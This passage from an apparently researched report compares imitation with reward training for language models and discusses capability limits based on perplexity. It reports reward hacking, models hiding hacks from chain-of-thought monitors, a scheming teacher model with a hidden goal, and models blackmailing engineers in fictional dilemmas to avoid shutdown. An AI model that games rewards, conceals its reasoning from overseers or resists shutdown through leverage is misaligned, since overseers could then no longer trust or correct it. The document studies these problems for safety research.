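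**Control over the reasoning.** A model that can shape its chain of thought on request might also be able to keep something out of it. In March 2026 OpenAI published tests of whether models can obey instructions about how to reason. Most did badly, which is good for monitoring. Control increased with model size and fell with more post-training. According to The Decoder, reward training reduced control by more than a factor of ten. But in November Wang and colleagues reported that reward training and model-generated data can increase it. The March trends came from open-weight models, so both findings may be right for the models tested, and there is no general rule yet. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist.

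When the grader can see the chain of thought, training with reward clearly makes the model less likely to mention its reward hacks there. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run of this kind. The share of reward hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

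Developers try not to let graders see a model's reasoning during training, but Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so by accident in some training runs. Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that rewarding safe-looking outputs can make the reasoning look safe too, even when no grader reads it. Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), extra training that encouraged models to keep information about the output in their reasoning restored much of the monitorability that other training had destroyed. It also improved monitorability in models that hadn't lost any.

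Models reason in English because they were trained by imitation, but both kinds of training affect how much of their real thinking appears in that reasoning. At present, better pretraining seems to be the more consistent threat to this transparency, while reward training does the most harm when developers score the reasoning itself.

### Set against reward hacking

In ordinary use, faults copied from data seem to be rarer than faults learned from reward. An accurate imitator repeats a fault about as often as the fault appears in its data, whereas reward can turn a rare exploit into a habit, as it did in the number-puzzle experiment. The high rates in this section come from questions chosen to elicit errors or from data that researchers deliberately made bad. A rate of misaligned answers to eight questions also can't be compared with a rate of exploits on technical tasks, because they measure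 different things.

Imitation's advantage in foreseeability is smaller than it first appears. A developer can read imitation data in advance, remove the offending examples and train again. This helps with popular misconceptions and visible cheating. It helps much less with personas, and the late-2026 results show that it can fail entirely, because the monitor passes the data or because the harm appears only in a mixture. With reward training, developers at least know to look for flaws in the checker, since an exploit needs one, whereas a persona can affect the model's behaviour on any subject.

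**Severity.** Among the failures that researchers can attribute to one kind of training, those from reward hacking have so far been more severe. Sydney wrote threats but had no way to carry them out, and most misaligned answers in the insecure-code experiment were only offensive or bad advice. The model that Anthropic trained in hackable environments attacked other organisations' systems in simulation. Part of the difference is that a 2023 chatbot had few tools and a 2026 agent has many. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Those models had learned from both imitation and reward, but self-preservation is a common motive in human text, and blackmail is harmful whether or not training rewards it.

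Faults learned by imitation seem easier to undo. Miles Wang and colleagues realigned an emergently misaligned model by training it on a few hundred good examples, and realistic post-training removed the worst effects of the documents about reward hacking. But such repairs may not last if the model is later rewarded for the fault. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models until they showed very little reward-seeking, then trained them in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, and the models that had earlier been trained on documents about a reward-seeking Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the rest.

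## Getting the same ability with less reward training

Few developers will choose between pure imitation and pure reward training. They usually have a level of ability in mind and can reach it with different mixes of the two. In *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Leong (2024) asked whether a model with less reward training is safer than an equally capable model with more.

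Most respondents thought the amount of reward training was the wrong thing to measure. One pointed out that reward teaches some risky things that a useful model needs anyway, such as pursuing a goal competently and knowing roughly what it can do. If reward doesn't teach these, something else has to, and the risk remains. So a developer should cut the reward training that adds danger without adding much usefulness. The same respondent sorted the types of reward training roughly as follows (the examples are from earlier sections).

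| What earns reward | Example | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Results, reached by strategies that people wouldn't think of or understand | AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar moves, if a model made such moves in the real world | High |
| Results, judged by a checker that the model does in fact exploit | DeepSeek-R1-Zero's empty file with invented accuracy figures | High |
| A person's opinion after reading the whole attempt | Training on human preferences | Lower, mostly flattery and some lying |
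| Good individual steps, judged by skilled people | Marking each stage of a proof | Low, but expensive |

The person who made this ranking thought that wildly superhuman systems would eventually need the first type, but that people could get nearly everything they want without it. This person also expected companies that ignored safety to do too much of the first two types and too little of the last, because enlarging a model is easier than paying experts to grade its steps.

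Later experiments support the warning about exploitable checkers. Khursheed and colleagues found that the same amount of practice led to far more cheating when it included loopholes. The amount of practice may also matter, since o3's tendency to side with its grader grew over a single training run.

### How much room the reward leaves

Another answer was that the risk depends on how many different solutions earn the reward. For example, a two-legged robot might be trained to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. If it earns reward only at the summit, any way of getting there counts, including using a bug in the physics simulator that throws it across the map. If it loses a little reward for every misplaced toe, the only solution left is close to ordinary walking, and the training is nearly imitation.

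A robot that starts from nothing will never reach the summit, so it will never learn from rewards given only there, even though these seem to be the rewards to avoid. Reward training works in practice because something else, such as a good base model, has already narrowed the search. The answer concluded that most usable reward training is less alarming than it sounds.

A critic replied that training can have enough structure to succeed and still leave enough freedom to surprise its designers. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is an example. Someone reading its code could predict that it would probably win at chess, but not which strategies it would use. The other side accepted this. Today's coding agents seem to be a similar case. Pretraining makes them capable enough to earn reward on long tasks, and they are rewarded for passing a test at the end, almost regardless of how they pass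 it.

### A smarter model for the same usefulness

The main drawback of using less reward training is that the model needs more underlying ability. If reward doesn't teach the model to use its knowledge well, it needs more knowledge, or more skill at each step, to be equally useful. The view behind the ranking is that this could require a much smarter model, and that much of the danger comes from how smart the model is.

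*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from late 2024, argues for avoiding reward anyway. It contrasts models that only predict text with models that learn to solve hard problems for reward, which it calls open-ended RL. According to the essay, a text predictor is under only weak pressure to exceed human ability. It isn't trained to plan ahead, so it has no incentive for strategic deception, and people can read its reasoning. Open-ended RL rewards planning, has no natural stopping point at human level, and may lead a model to hide useful information in reasoning that looks normal. The essay accepts software that calls a text predictor many times, and also training on human preferences, because that adds little ability.

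One commenter took the opposite view about models of equal ability, preferring a weaker text predictor trained with reward to reason in writing over a stronger one that reasons internally. The commenter agreed that adding reward to a given base model increases the risk. But knowing only a model's test scores, the commenter would worry more if it had reached them without written reasoning. The essay's author replied that an opaque network still produces every token of the reasoning, and that reward makes the network more powerful and harder to predict.

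The essay and the commenter disagree less than they seem to, because the essay compares models that share a base and the commenter compares models with the same level of ability. Later evidence is split in the same way. The comparison of DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3 favours the essay, while OpenAI's finding that smaller models that reason at length are easier to monitor favours the commenter.

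The essay's author also objected to comparing models at equal ability, since the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level. This is a fair point about policy. If giving up reward would leave the world with weaker models, a comparison at equal ability leaves out the main benefit. Leong's concern was that matching today's ability without reward requires a stronger base model, and anyone who later adds reward training to that model will get something more capable than today's models.

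### Teaching good behaviour in pretraining

If reward training is risky, developers might at least avoid using it to make models behave well. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* argues for teaching good behavior in pretraining instead. It describes reward training as a contest in which the learner will find and exploit any flaw in the rater's ratings, whereas prediction involves no such contest. If 99% of the training examples are good and 1% are bad, a capable model should behave well about 99% of the time, at least in situations like those in its data.

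In the proposed method, developers add many examples of an AI behaving well to the pretraining data and label good and bad behaviour throughout. The model learns to produce both and to tell them apart. When people use the model, the software prompts it only for text with the "good" label. Developers keep the bad examples because a model that had never seen bad behaviour couldn't recognise it. The post draws on two papers, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) and *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues), and reports that in both, this approach worked clearly better than teaching the same kind of lesson in fine-tuning.

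The post also suggests that the problem of giving an AI the intended goals is now basically solved, which is much too strong. An agent that acts badly 1% of the time, independently at each step, has a 63% chance of at least one bad action in 100 steps. The post proposes combining several models and letting them vote. If three models were each right 99% of the time and made errors independently, the majority would be wrong only 0.03% of the time, but copies of one model don't make errors independently. The insecure-code and mixed-data experiments also show that how often a model behaves a certain way can differ a lot from how often that behaviour appears in its training data.

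A commenter raised the more basic objection that prediction has limits and powerful abilities will need reward training, whatever developers do about alignment. The commenter had expected this since about 2020 and saw the rise of reward-trained reasoning as partial confirmation. A reply in the same discussion argued that a system at or above human level will inevitably find flaws in its scoring, except perhaps where the score comes from something like a proof checker.

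If the commenter is right, good pretraining can still help by making bad behaviour rarer at the start of reward training, though how much it helps depends on the training recipe. Khursheed and colleagues used character training for the same purpose later in training, but it only slowed the damage when the reward worked against it.

### Turning reward-trained skill into imitated skill

Distillation might let a developer use reward to discover a skill and then teach it to the deployed model by imitation. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* mainly considers students that start from the same base model as their reward-trained teacher. Distillation takes very little compute compared with the reward training, because the student doesn't have to find the solutions by trial and error.

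Redwood hopes that imitating a reward-trained model can be safer than using it, because the developer can choose what the student model sees. During reward training, developers have to use whichever tasks teach the most, even if the model cheats on many of them. Once they have a skilled model, they can generate examples on any tasks they like and throw out the bad ones. One objection in the 2024 discussion was that imitation shouldn't be any safer than using the original model, which is true if the copy is perfect.

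A filter also works better here than in reward training, where an exploit can keep spreading on hard tasks even if the filter catches most cases. In distillation, nothing selects for the cheats that the filter misses. If the teacher cheats in a fraction $h$ of its examples and the filter catches a fraction $c$ of those without flagging honest work, the share of cheats in what is left is

$$\frac{h(1-c)}{h(1-c) + (1-h)}.$$

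If a filter catches 95% of cheats, about 0.8% of the remaining examples will be cheats when the teacher cheats 13.9% of the time, as R1-Zero did. If the teacher cheats 97% of the time, 62% will be, so filtering alone isn't enough for a teacher that cheats that often. Redwood therefore suggests first fine-tuning the teacher to behave well on the tasks used for distillation. This wouldn't have to fix any deeper problems in the teacher, as long as its examples were clean.

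Even 0.8% may be too much if the student later gets its own reward training, since a similar share of bad demonstrations was enough to cause widespread cheating in the number-puzzle experiment.

#### A hidden goal might not survive the copying

Redwood's more speculative hope applies when the teacher is a *coherent schemer*, which consistently pursues one hidden goal and behaves well in the meantime. Many characters could have produced that good behaviour, some honest and some scheming for different reasons. A student that learns only from the behaviour might therefore end up representing a mixture of these characters instead of the one that wrote the examples.

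Such a mixture would probably be safer even if most of the characters were schemers. They wouldn't all follow the same plan, and some would have plans poor enough for people to detect. A character that the student only predicts has no direct control over the student's internal activity, so it would be less able to resist further training. The developer could then train the student on examples from people or from a weaker, trusted model, and add a little reward training to restore the skill. One version puts the label "Potentially misaligned AI" or "Fully aligned AI" before each example during distillation, depending on its kind, and applies the later reward only under the second label.

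Any of these steps could fail. The teacher's writing may contain enough peculiarities for the student to infer exactly which character it is copying, including how that character would act in a situation it has been waiting for. The later reward could also make the student more like the scheming teacher, because the teacher's behaviour is the most capable behaviour the student can already imitate. And if training a capable model tends to produce a schemer whatever method the developer uses, distillation will produce one too.

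#### What gets copied

Visible cheating in the teacher's examples is the fault the student will most predictably copy, and a filter can remove much of it. Subtler faults are harder to filter out. A teacher that sabotages safety research could do so through errors that no reviewer would notice, and the student would learn to make them too.

Redwood suggests questioning the student about its examples while it is still learning. At the start, the student is too weak to understand the sabotage, and by the end it may be misaligned and lie about it. At some point in between, it may understand what is wrong with an example and still report it honestly. Training on the most suspicious examples last would make that period easier to find.

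The examples can also carry traits that no reader could find, as in the experiment with number sequences. That effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones. This is a drawback for Redwood's main case, where the student needs little training because it is the teacher's own base model. A student from a different base model would need more training, but it probably wouldn't pick up traits this way.

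There is some evidence that distillation can avoid passing on a model's unwanted traits. Redwood cites *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a 2025 paper on removing dangerous knowledge. Training a model to stop showing such knowledge often leaves it intact, and a little further training brings it back. In the paper's experiments, a new model trained from random parameters on the first model's outputs learned the visible behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. A hidden goal may still be passed on, though, because it could influence the outputs in small ways throughout.

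Redwood calls these techniques mildly to moderately promising. They at least take little compute to study. A researcher can repeat the distillation with one kind of example removed and see whether the student model still cheats, whereas repeating the original reward training would take far too much compute.

### A limit on how well models predict text

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how to slow AI development, and their argument depends on the equal-ability question. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives figures on how well the company's base models predict text. Pachocki thinks the field's many methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The post proposes perplexity as a measure companies could share. Each company could adopt common limits based partly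 on perplexity, and not pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability. They suggest using Pachocki's measure as the yardstick.

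Perplexity is useful for this because it summarises broad ability in one number, it doesn't hit a maximum score as most tests do, and developers can measure it before reward training starts. It also tracks a specific danger, since models with lower perplexity tend to do more unwritten reasoning.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reward. The figures below come from a Chinese news account of Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index is Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

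| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so an OpenAI figure can't be compared with an Anthropic one. Among OpenAI's models, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly reads OpenAI's graph as showing that its base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came after pretraining.

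The table also allows a rough estimate of how much prediction would have to improve to replace reward training. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. If that rate held, matching o3 through better prediction alone would take a loss of about 0.84. OpenAI's newest models are well below that (GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761), but GPT-5.5, released long after o3, still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. Matching o3 this way was therefore possible in principle, but it would have meant waiting for a much better base model. This estimate extrapolates from two models, neither of them a pure imitator, so it gives only a sense of scale.

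#### How much a limit would slow things down

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models would improve if perplexity stopped falling. Ivanov analyzed 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's capability index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

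On these figures, models would gain about 14 points over two years under a strict limit, instead of 27. All of that gain would come from methods other than better pretraining, such as fine-tuning, distillation and reward training, compared with about half of the gain without the limit. Ivanov doubts that the one-half figure applies to the leading closed models. The figure also describes companies that were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, companies would put more effort into the other methods, so the limit might slow them by less than half.

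Kaplan bases a safety argument on this shift. If pretraining were capped, companies would build smaller base models and train them much harder on reward. Anthropic runs thousands of reward environments, and intense training can amplify a flaw in any of them. Kaplan also gives misconduct scores (lower is better) from automated audits of four Claude models post-trained in the same period.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misconduct score |
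|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan takes this as early evidence that a better base model learns more from alignment training. The scores fit that reading, but the models with better bases are also more capable, so they have less need to cheat. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, as Kaplan acknowledges, so its score may overstate how well it behaves. In Gray Swan's tests, it cheated exactly as often as Opus 5.5.

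Kaplan concedes that better predictors do more of their reasoning out of sight, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models could. This is the point that most favours OpenAI's proposal. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring, and that capping pretraining while leaving reward training free is riskier on balance. That is a judgment, and the four audit scores only weakly support it. OpenAI's limit addresses the right problem if hidden reasoning is the greater danger, but if flawed rewards are, it would push companies towards the more dangerous way of gaining the same ability.

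Loss is also easy to manipulate. Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan gives more realistic examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making its model's loss look worse.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after all training is finished. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists these as a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies to check them. A capability score measures ability regardless of how a model gained it, so it wouldn't push developers towards or away from reward training. The monitoring tests would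 put some pressure on both imitation and reward training, because a model could fail them through hidden reasoning or through habits learned from a flawed reward.
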